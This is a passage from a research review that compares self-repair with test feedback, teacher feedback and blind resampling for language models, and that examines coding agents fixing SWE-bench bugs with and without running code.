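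Longer prompts might also distract small models. Verma added two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt and found no significant change in accuracy. This is limited evidence against distraction, because Verma tested the examples on a single attempt, while the loss from showing failed code built up over as many as eight retries.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured what six small models that use software tools did after a tool call failed and the call and its error message were added to the transcript. Their most likely next output reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the transcript, and the wording of the error mattered much less. The rate may not apply to programs, which are much longer than tool calls, but the copying is of the same kind.

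Across Verma's six combinations of model and precision, the penalty for showing a failed program fell as first-attempt accuracy rose. Verma argues that a stronger model's failures are better starting points. But part of the trend is arithmetic, because a weaker model leaves more tasks unsolved on the first attempt, and retries can differ only on those tasks. As a share of those tasks, the penalty was 14–18% for every model with 3 billion parameters or fewer, about 11% for the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, and under 7% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. The penalty still falls on this measure, but only because of the last two models.

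### Tasks that eight attempts had not solved

Retries matter most on tasks that a model rarely solves, and İşcan tested only those. The experiment used tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ and three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. It covered 290 model-task pairs in which none of the model's eight earlier programs had passed all the visible tests. Each condition allowed four new programs per pair. Prompts that included code showed the failed program that had passed the most visible tests so far.

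| Added to the original prompt | Pairs passing visible tests | Pairs passing hidden tests too |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 42 | 26 |
| Failed program | 13 | 8 |
| Failed program and generic advice (placebo) | 15 | 11 |
| Failing tests | 23 | 15 |
| Failed program and failing tests | 35 | 26 |

All three conditions with code included a sentence saying the solution had failed and asking for a different, corrected one. The failed program and this sentence alone led to the fewest solved pairs, 8. Adding failing tests, six at most, raised the total to 26, while a placebo of generic advice in the same layout raised it only to 11. The 15-pair difference is unlikely to be chance.

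Even so, the full feedback only tied with blind resampling. The two methods solved mostly different tasks, with six pairs in common. Feedback produced 17 of its 26 solutions in the first two rounds, compared with 8 for resampling, so a shorter loop might have favoured feedback. İşcan did not plan that comparison in advance, and the numbers are small.

İşcan also tested a prompt that asked for a different solution but included no code. This led to 23 solved pairs, close to the 26 from blind resampling, so the request itself probably did little harm. The harm appeared when the prompt included the failed program, but this also roughly tripled the prompt's length, and the experiment could not separate the two effects.

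### Why the placebo results differ

Verma found no measurable benefit from test facts over a placebo, whereas İşcan found a clear one. The choice of models explains some of this difference. Of the 15-pair advantage İşcan found, 7 pairs came from the smallest model, which Verma did not test. But both tested Qwen2.5-Coder at 1.5 billion parameters and DeepSeek-Coder at 1.3 billion. On MBPP+ in İşcan's data, those two models solved 12 tasks with the test facts and 3 with the placebo, so the choice of models leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

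Task selection is a more likely reason. Verma retried every task that a model had failed once, and many of these needed only another try. Blind resampling eventually solved 42% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's initial failures, but only 9% of İşcan's pairs. Tasks that almost any retry solves dilute the difference between feedback and placebo, because the model would usually solve them without the test facts. İşcan also gave the models the best of at least eight failed programs, and facts about a nearly correct program may be easier to use.

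A later experiment gave little support to that last idea. In the original data, feedback beat blind resampling by 10 pairs among those where the best failed program had passed at least a third of the visible tests. İşcan then generated new programs for 69 such pairs. This time feedback beat resampling by 6 pairs, which could be chance, and beat the placebo by 1.

The two experiments also scored success differently. Verma used the same tests for feedback and final scoring, while İşcan also required programs to pass hidden tests. Verma's scoring should have favoured test feedback, so it doesn't explain why feedback did no better than the placebo. Hidden tests made more difference to İşcan's comparison of feedback with resampling. On the visible tests alone, resampling led full feedback by 42 passes to 35, but 16 of resampling's passing programs failed the hidden tests, compared with 9 of feedback's.

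The two results disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Across Verma's six combinations of model and precision, test feedback beat the placebo by up to 2.6 points in five and tied with it in the other. None of the leads was statistically significant, but together they are compatible with a small benefit. İşcan's 15 pairs amount to about 5 points. That result was also unstable. In a separate sample of 60 pairs, three were solved only with the placebo and one only with the test facts.

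Both sets of results are consistent with a small benefit from the facts. The evidence is stronger that showing a small model its failed program without those facts does harm. Neither researcher found that feedback beat blind resampling overall.

### Kinds of feedback for larger models

The content of test output makes a more consistent difference in larger models. *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 572 faulty functions from HumanEval, larger coding projects and real bug reports. Each model had one chance to repair each function with each type of feedback. The table shows the average percentage repaired.

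| Feedback | Repaired |
|---|---|
| Review by a model without the solution | 48.8 |
| Static analysis, which checks code without running it | 49.2 |
| A notice that the code is wrong | 53.1 |
| Test output | 57.9 |
| Review by a model with the solution | 62.9 |
| Tests, static analysis, notice and informed review together | 63.6 |

All five models scored 3.4 to 6.7 points higher with test output than with the bare notice. The advantage usually lasted through three rounds of repair. On HumanEval, for example, GPT-4o reached 93.9% with test output and 85.2% with the notice. Claude 3.5 was an exception, with 88.4% for test output and 89.1% for the notice, but it did better with test output on the other two sets of tasks.

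Static analysis and review by a model without the solution both led to fewer repairs than saying only that the code was wrong. Dai and colleagues describe a function that failed because a call passed it too many arguments. The test output showed the mismatch, and the model fixed it. The review by the model without the solution included several suggestions about other parts of the code, and the resulting program was more complicated and still had the original fault.

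These results don't show that self-repair beats writing a fresh program, because the experiment didn't include blind resampling for comparison. The models also weren't repairing their own failed attempts. Many of the faulty functions were correct solutions into which a script or GPT-4o-mini had inserted a mistake. Staying close to the existing code works well when one small edit will fix it, so anchoring should do much less harm here than in Verma's experiment.

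### Tests that the model writes itself

Often no tests exist for the code people want, but a model can write its own. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared self-written tests with the benchmark's tests. Each of four models wrote ten tests per problem, ran its programs on them and revised any program that failed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after two rounds of revision when the prompt included full details of each failure.

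| Model | HumanEval+, first answer | Supplied tests | Own tests | MBPP+, first answer | Supplied tests | Own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 | 76.5 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 79.3 | 77.0 | 86.0 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 67.1 | 71.2 | 78.6 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 75.6 | 70.6 | 74.3 | 69.0 |

All the models improved with supplied tests, but none improved with tests it wrote itself. The difficulty was predicting the correct outputs for those tests. On HumanEval, about 90% of the expected outputs in GPT-4o's tests were right, but only 59% of its test suites were entirely correct, and a single wrong expected output can make a correct program fail.

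About 80% of GPT-4o's incorrect programs on HumanEval failed the tests it wrote, but so did 38% of its correct ones. Because most of its programs were correct, the loop sent 3.4 correct programs for revision for every incorrect one. Revision could raise accuracy only if the share of flagged incorrect programs it fixed was more than 3.4 times the share of flagged correct programs it broke.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o's first programs were right only 46% of the time. Its tests flagged more wrong programs than right ones, so accuracy could have risen even if GPT-4o had fixed a somewhat smaller share of the flagged wrong programs than it broke of the flagged right ones. When GPT-4o was told only that its program had failed, accuracy rose to 49.1% after two rounds. The other three models did not improve on LiveCodeBench, mainly because they turned correct programs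 into wrong ones on the easy problems.

Detailed feedback helped when the tests were supplied and hurt when the model wrote its own. With supplied tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 94.5% on HumanEval+ when it saw the details of each failure and 92.7% when it saw only the verdict. With its own tests, it scored 79.3% with the details and 86.6% with only the verdict. A wrong expected value gives the model a specific false target, whereas the model can still keep its program if it sees only a wrong verdict.

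Chen and colleagues also tried removing both the verdict and the expected output. The model saw only the values of the program's variables at each stage of a run and had to judge whether the program was correct. This avoided the worst losses and raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench by 0.5 to 1.6 points for all four models after two rounds. GPT-4o also gained 2.6 points on MBPP+, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 1.8 points on HumanEval+.

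The weakness of self-written tests fits a pattern found across other kinds of feedback. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked sources of feedback from formal verifiers down to a model's unaided judgement. Researchers tended to demonstrate more improvement with sources higher in the ranking. Self-written tests combine the two ends, since the computer runs the program exactly but the model supplies the expected answer.

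### How far the small-model results extend

There is good evidence that, for models with up to about 3 billion parameters, fresh attempts at short Python functions beat or at least match repairs based on test output. With such a model, it is probably better to discard a failed program and try again. Verma's results suggest that repair's disadvantage mostly disappears by 7 billion parameters, and the small differences Arimbur found between the two methods at 8 to 70 billion parameters are consistent with that.

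The anchoring penalty may not apply to frontier models. Verma's trend suggests that it doesn't, and Dai and colleagues found that larger models made some use of the facts in test output. Even if the penalty disappeared, showing that feedback beats another attempt would require a comparison with blind resampling, and Arimbur did not include the Gemini models in that comparison.

Simple benchmarks can no longer show whether repair beats resampling for the strongest models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, left only six HumanEval problems unsolved after repair, and a better model would leave even fewer on which the two methods could differ. Arimbur also tried 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, where Flash went from 0% to 16% over five attempts. Flash struggled at first partly because of the required input and output format, and Arimbur again did not include a resampling condition.

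Results from full repositories suggest that the benefits of test output may be modest. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) examined repairs by coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and found that most took a single edit and did not need feedback from running the code.

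## How much of a correct hint models use

Olausson and colleagues found that GPT-4 repaired more of its programs when human programmers explained the fault. Other researchers have gone further, using explanations written with access to the correct answer. If the model still fails with such an explanation, missing information is less likely to be the reason.

### Ten rounds of feedback from a model with the answer

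Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, ran this experiment with five solvers: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Whenever a solver got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini compared its answer with the correct one and, where the dataset had one, a worked solution, then wrote feedback on the mistake. A filter removed the final answer if the feedback contained it. The solver then tried again with all its earlier attempts and feedback in the prompt, for up to ten rounds.

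Two of the nine tasks were competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), two tested factual recall (TriviaQA and PopQA), and three were multiple-choice exams (MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA, a set of hard science questions). The other two involved multiplying five-digit numbers. In one, the solver had to treat the numbers as base 16, so ordinary decimal arithmetic gave the wrong result.

The three Llama models also received two weaker grades of feedback: a bare statement that the answer was wrong, and feedback that the solver wrote for itself while seeing the correct answer. The bare statement carries almost no information, so comparing it with GPT-4.1 mini's feedback shows what the explanation adds. On AIME, the explanation added 26.7 points for both Llama 3.3 and Maverick and 33.3 for Scout, but AIME has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to eight to ten problems per model. On GPQA, the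 explanation added between 6.6 and 13.1 points.

Ten tries would raise accuracy even without useful feedback, but Jiang and colleagues did not test resampling without it. A rough comparison is still possible because they sampled Llama 3.3 100 times on each question to see how often it was right. On a question that it gets right at most 10% of the time, at least one of ten independent tries would be right at most 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With feedback, Llama 3.3 eventually solved 73% of such multiplication problems and 75% of such TriviaQA questions. The true advantage is probably larger, since only 4–5% of the model's first answers to these questions were right, and ten tries at 5% would succeed about 40% of the time. However, some of the TriviaQA gain may come from hints that nearly gave the answer away.

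### The ceiling and the failures below it

All the solvers levelled off, usually after two to four rounds of quick improvement. Jiang and colleagues compared their final scores with a ceiling, the accuracy of an ideal model that acted on all the feedback it received. They don't write out the calculation, but their description implies

ceiling = final accuracy + (share of problems still unsolved) × (share of those failures due to resistance)

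Resistance is a solver's failure to incorporate clear, correct feedback. Suppose a solver finishes at 90% accuracy, and resistance accounts for 63% of its remaining failures. Its ceiling, the accuracy it would reach without resistance, is then 96.3%. Most of the other 3.7% are failures due to bad feedback.

Even the best solvers finished 15 to 25 points below the ceiling on AIME (about five to seven problems) and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA (about 6 to 16 of the 198 questions). Both Claude models became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication. No solver exceeded 20% on the base-16 version, where the ceiling was also lower because the feedback contained mistakes.

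The ceiling depends on how the failures are labelled, because by this formula a solver's distance below it is the share of all problems lost to resistance. OpenAI's o4-mini labelled the failures. The table shows, in percent, how it divided the problems that the Claude models had still not solved after ten rounds.

| Task | Solver | Resistance | Bad feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7 | 64.6 | 28.0 | 7.4 |
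| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 62.8 | 30.8 | 6.4 |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7 | 72.4 | 25.0 | 2.6 |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 71.7 | 28.3 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 85.7 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | Both | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Two human annotators checked a sample of these labels, and their judgements matched o4-mini's 96% of the time. Bad feedback was most common on MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, where GPT-4.1 mini had the final answer but no worked solution. The 100% figures are based on few cases. The GPQA split of 85.7% and 14.3% is consistent with six failures of one kind and one of the other.

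The label also covers both solvers that disregard a hint and solvers that try to incorporate it but can't. One published example looks like the second kind. The problem asks for the chance that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. The answer is 1/2, because each quarter of the rectangle has the centre at one corner and a corner of the rectangle opposite, and the line of points equally far from both cuts the quarter in half. Llama 4 Scout assumed that the region near the centre was a half-size rectangle and answered 1/4. The feedback correctly explained that the boundaries are perpendicular bisectors and usually run at a slant. When the researchers asked Scout whether its understanding had changed, it replied that it had and restated the point accurately. In its next attempt, it mentioned the bisectors but described the region as a square and answered 1/4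 again.

Another published example is much weaker evidence of resistance. The question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution, and Scout chose wheat. The feedback was to look for the first crop that had shown dramatic improvements in yield. This gave no reason to reject wheat, and Scout did not change its answer. Historians usually trace the Green Revolution to Norman Borlaug's wheat programme in Mexico, so Scout had good grounds for keeping its answer. If a case like this counts as clear and accurate feedback, the labels probably overstate resistance on factual questions.

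### What predicts that an answer won't change

Of the possible causes that Jiang and colleagues examined, only confidence was clearly related to resistance. They gave Llama 3.3 and Scout feedback on a question, sampled 50 new answers, and grouped those that reached the same final answer. They then calculated the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the estimated probability of the i-th distinct answer. The entropy H is 0 when all the samples agree and about 0.69 when they split evenly between two answers. Feedback corrected almost none of the initial errors where entropy was close to zero, but 40–80% of them where it was high.

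Jiang and colleagues had earlier ruled out overconfidence as a reason that solvers fail to correct their answers. Their first measure of confidence, the average probability that a solver gave to each token of its initial answer, did not consistently predict improvement. Their published paper instead reports that high-confidence answers resist correction.

It is less clear that confidence causes the resistance. The 50 samples came after the feedback, so low entropy shows that the solver kept giving the same answer despite the feedback. Repeating a wrong answer after feedback is close to what resistance means, so entropy may describe resistance more than explain it. The two still differ, because a solver that accepted the correction every time would also have low entropy.

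Other explanations fit the results less well. On PopQA, Llama 3.3 showed no consistent difference between famous and obscure subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit, so longer calculations did not make feedback less useful. The models also failed on different questions. Of the 141 multiplication problems that at least one of the three Llama models never solved, all three failed on only 1, compared with 2 of 29 on GPQA and 5 of 14 on AIME. A wrong answer key or an impossible question would have made all three models fail, so such flaws can't explain most failures on these tasks.

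Asking a solver whether it has understood the feedback is not a reliable way to tell if it has. Solvers replied more than 95% of the time that they understood the feedback, and more than 96% of the time that they would update their view, but they often repeated the mistake.

Making the solvers repeat themselves less helped somewhat. Increasing the randomness of their answers in each round produced little improvement, because new answers were often wrong too. Jiang and colleagues then had Scout and Maverick write 25 answers per round, discarded any final answer that had already proved wrong, and picked one of the rest at random. Accuracy rose on all four tasks they tried but still fell short of the ceiling. Some of the shortfall therefore came from repetition, which resembles the anchoring on failed code that Verma found. The rest must have another cause, since these models could repeat an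 old answer only if all 25 were old.

### Thirteen students and thirteen teachers

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) added a baseline without feedback in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* They tested 13 open-weight models with 1 to 120 billion parameters in all 169 student-teacher pairings. The student had up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, the teacher pointed out the most important mistake and the student revised its work.

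Unlike GPT-4.1 mini in the earlier experiment, these teachers did not see the correct answer, but on two of the tasks they saw details of how the student's answer had failed. In the baseline, the student saw its failed attempt and a request to correct it, but no comments. A student might have done better by resampling blind, without its old answer in view, but this baseline did not test that. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within ten attempts, averaged over the students.

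| Task | Unguided retry | Own feedback | Average teacher | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 43.9 | 48.6 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
| Codeforces (competition programming) | 52.8 | 57.0 | 60.4 | 68.7 |
| BBEH Linguini (language puzzles) | 12.0 | 12.6 | 14.4 | 21.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 18.2 | 26.9 | 27.8 | 33.2 |

On Omni-MATH, students gained 20.7 points from unguided retries and 36.9 with their best teacher, so more than half of the improvement needed no feedback. The best-teacher result also somewhat overstates the benefit of feedback, because Cupiał and colleagues picked each student's best teacher after seeing the results. The average teacher, a safer measure, beat unguided retries by about 8 points on Omni-MATH and Codeforces and by about 2 on the language puzzles.

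The comparison on the grid puzzles is flawed. Gemma 4 31B got 10.5% right on its first attempt in the retry condition and 53.3% in the own-feedback condition, although the two conditions should have been identical until the first feedback arrived. Without that model, the averages would be about 17.9 for retry, 22.9 for own feedback and 29.7 for best teacher.

A student's own feedback was unreliable. On Omni-MATH it helped six of the 13 students, hurt six and made no difference to one. Qwen3.5-9B solved 62.9% of the problems with its own feedback and 34.4% without, whereas GPT-OSS-120B solved 61.5% with it and 67.8% without.

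### Why the student mattered more than the teacher

Cupiał and colleagues found that the student's identity alone accounted for 80–96% of the variation in gains across student-teacher pairs, depending on the task, and the teacher's for 1–13%. Still, the gap between a student's best and worst teacher averaged 9 to 16 points.

One reason for the imbalance is that the student has to turn a hint into a solution. On one grid puzzle, Gemma 4 31B correctly identified the output as four copies of a shape in a cross, but it flipped the copies instead of rotating them. Its teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, listed the correct rotation for each arm and noted that two of the rotated copies would swap height and width. Gemma still had to apply this to the shape and place every cell, and its next answer was right. A weaker student can fail at these steps however good the hint is. Llama 3.2 1B solved fewer than 1%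 of the grid puzzles even with its best teacher.

However, the gains in these figures include what the student would have gained by retrying alone, so they don't only measure how well it uses feedback. Qwen3.5-27B gained 59.0 points on Omni-MATH with its best teacher, one of the largest gains in the experiment, but it gained 49.6 points with no feedback at all. Across the 13 students, gains with and without feedback have a correlation of about 0.75. Some of the gains from retrying may not reflect better reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B went from about 12% to 62% just by retrying, which suggests that many of its first answers hit the limit of 8,192 tokens or were in the wrong format.

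The same problem affects the finding that first-try accuracy does not predict how well a model uses feedback. On Codeforces, GPT-OSS-120B started at 68.3% and reached 81.2%, averaged over all teachers, while Gemma 4 31B started at 57.5% and reached 91.1%. Cupiał and colleagues take this as evidence that solving a problem on the first try and acting on feedback are separate abilities. But Gemma gained 27.1 points from unguided retries and GPT-OSS-120B only 9.4, so most of the difference between their gains appeared without feedback. Feedback added about 6 points to Gemma's gain and 4 to GPT-OSS-120B's.

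The results on language puzzles support their claim better. Feedback from the average teacher raised Gemma's gain from 19.3 to 27.3 points, but GPT-OSS-120B, which did better than Gemma on the first attempt, gained about 12 points with or without it.

First-try accuracy also predicted teaching ability poorly. On Omni-MATH, Gemma 4 26B was the best teacher for 10 of the 13 students, though it solved only about 24% of the problems on its first try. GPT-OSS-120B solved more than half but was not the best teacher for any student. When Cupiał and colleagues compared pairs of teachers for the same student, the one with the lower first-try score was the better teacher 30–41% of the time. Finding the mistake in another model's work seems to require less ability than solving the whole problem, or at least a different ability.

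Small student models sometimes gained a lot from good teachers. Llama 3.1 8B solved 51.8% of the Omni-MATH problems with Gemma 4 26B as its teacher, and 24.6% when it retried without guidance. On Codeforces, Llama 3.2 1B went from 1.8% to 21.3% with GPT-OSS-120B as its teacher. A 1-billion-parameter model is unlikely to solve a fifth of these competition problems from light hints, so the teacher may have supplied much of the method. Cupiał and colleagues checked for leaked solutions on Omni-MATH and the language puzzles, but not on Codeforces.

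### A fix, a pointer and a bare "wrong"

In both experiments, feedback had to help without giving away the answer, but real users often tell a model exactly what to change. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested such messages in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026).

They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant one error in each. Gemini might swap cause and effect, leave out a crucial detail, replace a name or number, or reverse a condition. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts became a command to delete all accounts. Gemini also wrote three user messages about each error. One gave the fix, another only pointed out the problem, and the third said only that the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answers.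 The table shows the percentage of revisions that removed the planted error.

| Message | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What the problem is | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Each extra piece of information helped both models. Gemini's gains were small in absolute terms only because it found most of the errors without feedback. Of the errors that remained without feedback, the bare verdict removed 25% for Gemini and 20% for Qwen, naming the problem removed 47% and 33%, and giving the fix removed about 68% and 62%. Qwen still left a single planted error in place almost a fifth of the time when the message included instructions for correcting it.

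These rates may somewhat overstate Gemini's performance, because the same model had planted the errors it was looking for. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had worked, though its verdicts on this data agreed well with those of human annotators. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations. The share of complaints resolved rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. The judge agreed with the annotators much less often on these cases, so the exact figures are less reliable.

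Researchers who compare revisions only by overall quality can also wrongly conclude that a model made no use of a hint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 205 planted errors that Gemini had fixed with feedback but not without it, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better overall. It chose the corrected one only 54.6% of the time, and 34% of the time in equivalent cases from real conversations. It tended to reward changes of style, and it did worst on errors that Gemini 3 Flash could not find by itself.

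### Resistance or a limit of the test

The wording of the prompts, rather than the models themselves, might explain why the models used so little of the feedback. Jiang and colleagues listed the earlier attempts and feedback, then asked the solver to answer the question again without telling it to use the feedback. Cupiał and colleagues did tell their student models to use it, and those models also made most of their progress in the first few rounds, but the two studies used different models and problems. Neither group tested several wordings on the same solver, so nobody knows how much a better prompt would help.

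The amount of history in the prompt affects accuracy. Cupiał and colleagues normally showed only the latest exchange, but in a smaller experiment with the four Gemma models, they compared showing one exchange with showing five. With five, accuracy averaged over the ten attempts was about 9 points higher on Omni-MATH and 12 points higher on Codeforces. Some apparent failures to learn from feedback therefore occurred because the feedback was no longer in the prompt. Missing history can't explain Jiang and colleagues' results, because their solvers saw every earlier exchange.

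Poor feedback may explain many of the failures on factual questions. o4-mini attributed a quarter or more of them to the feedback, and the wheat example suggests that the true share is higher. Poor feedback is a less convincing explanation for the failures in mathematics. When the Gemma teachers could see the correct answer on Omni-MATH, average accuracy over the ten attempts rose only from 42.8% to 47.5%. A full worked solution did no better, at 47.1%.

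On the language puzzles, by contrast, showing teachers the answer raised the share solved within ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3%. Without it, the teachers apparently could not work out the correction. Part of the rise may have come from teachers leaking the solution to students. A judge model found that up to 5% of a teacher's messages gave it away, and at that rate a student that received nine messages would have a 37% chance of seeing the solution at least once.

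Multiple-choice questions offer the cleanest test, because using the feedback takes almost no skill. GPQA has four options, so a solver that crossed off each rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. When the feedback was only "wrong", Maverick got just 86% or so of the questions right in ten attempts, even with all its rejected answers in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues found that solvers often kept returning to one or two favourite options. Neither poor feedback nor a lack of knowledge can explain that, and a model should hardly need an instruction not to repeat an answer it has just seen rejected.

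So only some of the failures that Jiang and colleagues counted as resistance were resistance. In mathematics, many look more like Scout's failure with the rectangle, where the model could restate the correction but couldn't do the work that followed from it. Better feedback would help little in those cases unless it did more of that work for the model. When feedback spells out what is missing, models can use nearly all of it, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with Lee and colleagues' checklists and Gemini 3 Flash did with the planted errors.

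## Fixing repository bugs with and without running code

A coding agent collects its own feedback, whereas in the experiments described so far, a controlling program or another model supplied it. The agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for searching a code repository, editing files and running commands. It chooses each step until it submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

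*Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical bug. The web browser qutebrowser crashed when its settings held a number or a true-or-false value where the program expected a dictionary (a collection of named values). An agent fixing such a bug can write and run a script that reproduces the crash, use the error trace to locate the faulty function, and run tests to check its patch.

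In this case, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, ran code but still missed a crash. The faulty part of the program called eight helper functions, and the bug report mentioned looping over the settings. The agent wrote reproduction tests for the seven helpers that contained such a loop and missed the eighth, which had no loop but crashed on the same input.

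Running code also fills the prompt with test output and requires an environment with the right language version and dependencies for each repository. A full test suite can take from minutes to hours.

### Taking execution away

In *To Run or Not to Run* (June 2026), Lin, Zhu and colleagues measured how much running code helps agents fix bugs. They began with 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests score its patch. Agents ran tests 8.8 times per bug on average. The average for each agent and model ranged from 2.0 for mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2 to 18.7 for OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet.

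Tests passed more often late in a run than early. Lin and colleagues suggest that the agents' understanding improves as they work, but early tests are often supposed to fail because they are meant to reproduce the bug.

These records can't show how the agents would have done without tests, so the researchers ran an experiment on the first 100 bugs from SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 from SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had screened for quality. Three agents attempted every bug under five conditions, for 3,000 attempts in all. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

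In the strictest condition, the researchers prompted the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and did not install the project's dependencies. Other prompts limited the agent to one or three test runs, or reminded it that each run had a cost. The last condition set no limit. The table gives the percentage of bugs resolved.

| Agent and subset | No execution | Budget of one | Budget of three | Cost reminder | No limit |
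|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

On Lite, Claude Code resolved 63% of the bugs without execution and 64% with it. Banning execution cut its token use by 56% and its time by 48%. Codex's token use fell by only 13% on Lite and 1% on Verified. It used over 400,000 tokens per bug whether or not it ran code, so test output made up a small part of the tokens it used.

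The middle columns are less informative than they look, because the agents were only asked to keep to the budgets. With a budget of one, Claude Code still started more than six test runs per bug. OpenCode did best with that budget, but on Lite it started more test runs per bug (about 13) than it did with no limit (about 11). These counts don't fit Lin and colleagues' suggestion that fewer test results left more room in OpenCode's limited context.

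### Why test results changed so few outcomes

In 400 pairs of attempts, the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, solved 21 bugs only with unlimited execution and 16 only without it. The records of these attempts suggest several reasons why the numbers are so close.

Agents could usually find the fault by reading code. On bugs that Claude Code failed to solve both with and without execution, it still edited a correct file 86% of the time with execution and 85% without. For Codex, the figures were 91% and 89%. On bugs that Claude Code solved in both conditions, it edited a correct file at least 97% of the time in each, but this is weaker evidence because a successful patch almost has to change the right file. When Claude Code tried to reproduce a bug that it went on to solve, about half of the attempts gave it useful clues, such as a file name or line number. The rest ended in environment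 errors or uninformative output.

In 54–66% of attempts, depending on the agent and condition, the commercial agents also edited the code only once, so they never revised that edit in response to feedback. With no limit on execution, Codex changed its code after a test run on only 31% of bugs, while Claude Code did so on 67.5%.

When a patch was wrong, the agent's own checks often failed to reveal it. Among the bugs that each agent tested a patch for but failed to fix, 81% of Claude Code's and all of Codex's had at least one passing check. These were mostly false passes, but the percentages slightly overstate how often those occurred, because one passing run was enough to count even if another test failed or the agent edited the code afterwards. The paper is also inconsistent, reporting 84 shared failures for Claude Code in this analysis and 58 elsewhere.

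False passes on this scale are plausible because models write poor tests for bug reports. *REAgent* (2026) counts a set of tests as correct if it reproduces the bug, passes once the reference fix is in place, and breaks nothing that worked before. Tests that a model wrote directly from the report met this standard only 13% of the time. An agent that misreads a report will tend to write a wrong patch and a test that the patch passes. The larger problem here is that incorrect code passes faulty tests, whereas GPT-4o's faulty tests for short programs did harm mainly by rejecting correct code.

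A larger experiment on self-written tests supports the same conclusion. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on all 500 Verified bugs, using prompts that encouraged or discouraged writing new test files. The number of bugs each model solved changed by 0 to 13, and none of the changes was significant. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2.4% of the bugs and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The models could still run the project's existing tests, so the experiment measured only the value of writing new ones.

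OpenCode, by contrast, tested its patch on only about half of the bugs it failed to fix, and on those it saw a passing test just 11% of the time. Its weaker model usually made an error before a test could mislead it by passing on a wrong patch.

### Whether the gap is really zero

None of the differences between no execution and unlimited execution was statistically significant, but a test on 100 bugs can easily miss a real difference of a few points. Showing that two conditions are equal within a margin requires the whole range of plausible differences to fall inside that margin. Lin and colleagues chose a margin of 5 points, and only one of their six comparisons, Codex on Verified, met it. The plausible effect of execution there ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 4.8.

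Pooled across the commercial agents, which gives a tighter estimate, the agents solved five more bugs out of 400 with execution, a gain of 1.25 percentage points. If each pair of attempts is independent, the rough 95% range is from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 4.2. This rules out a large average benefit on these bugs, but a gain of 3 or 4 points is still possible. That would matter on this benchmark, since the first and third best models are only 2.6 points apart in Chen, Peng and colleagues' data.

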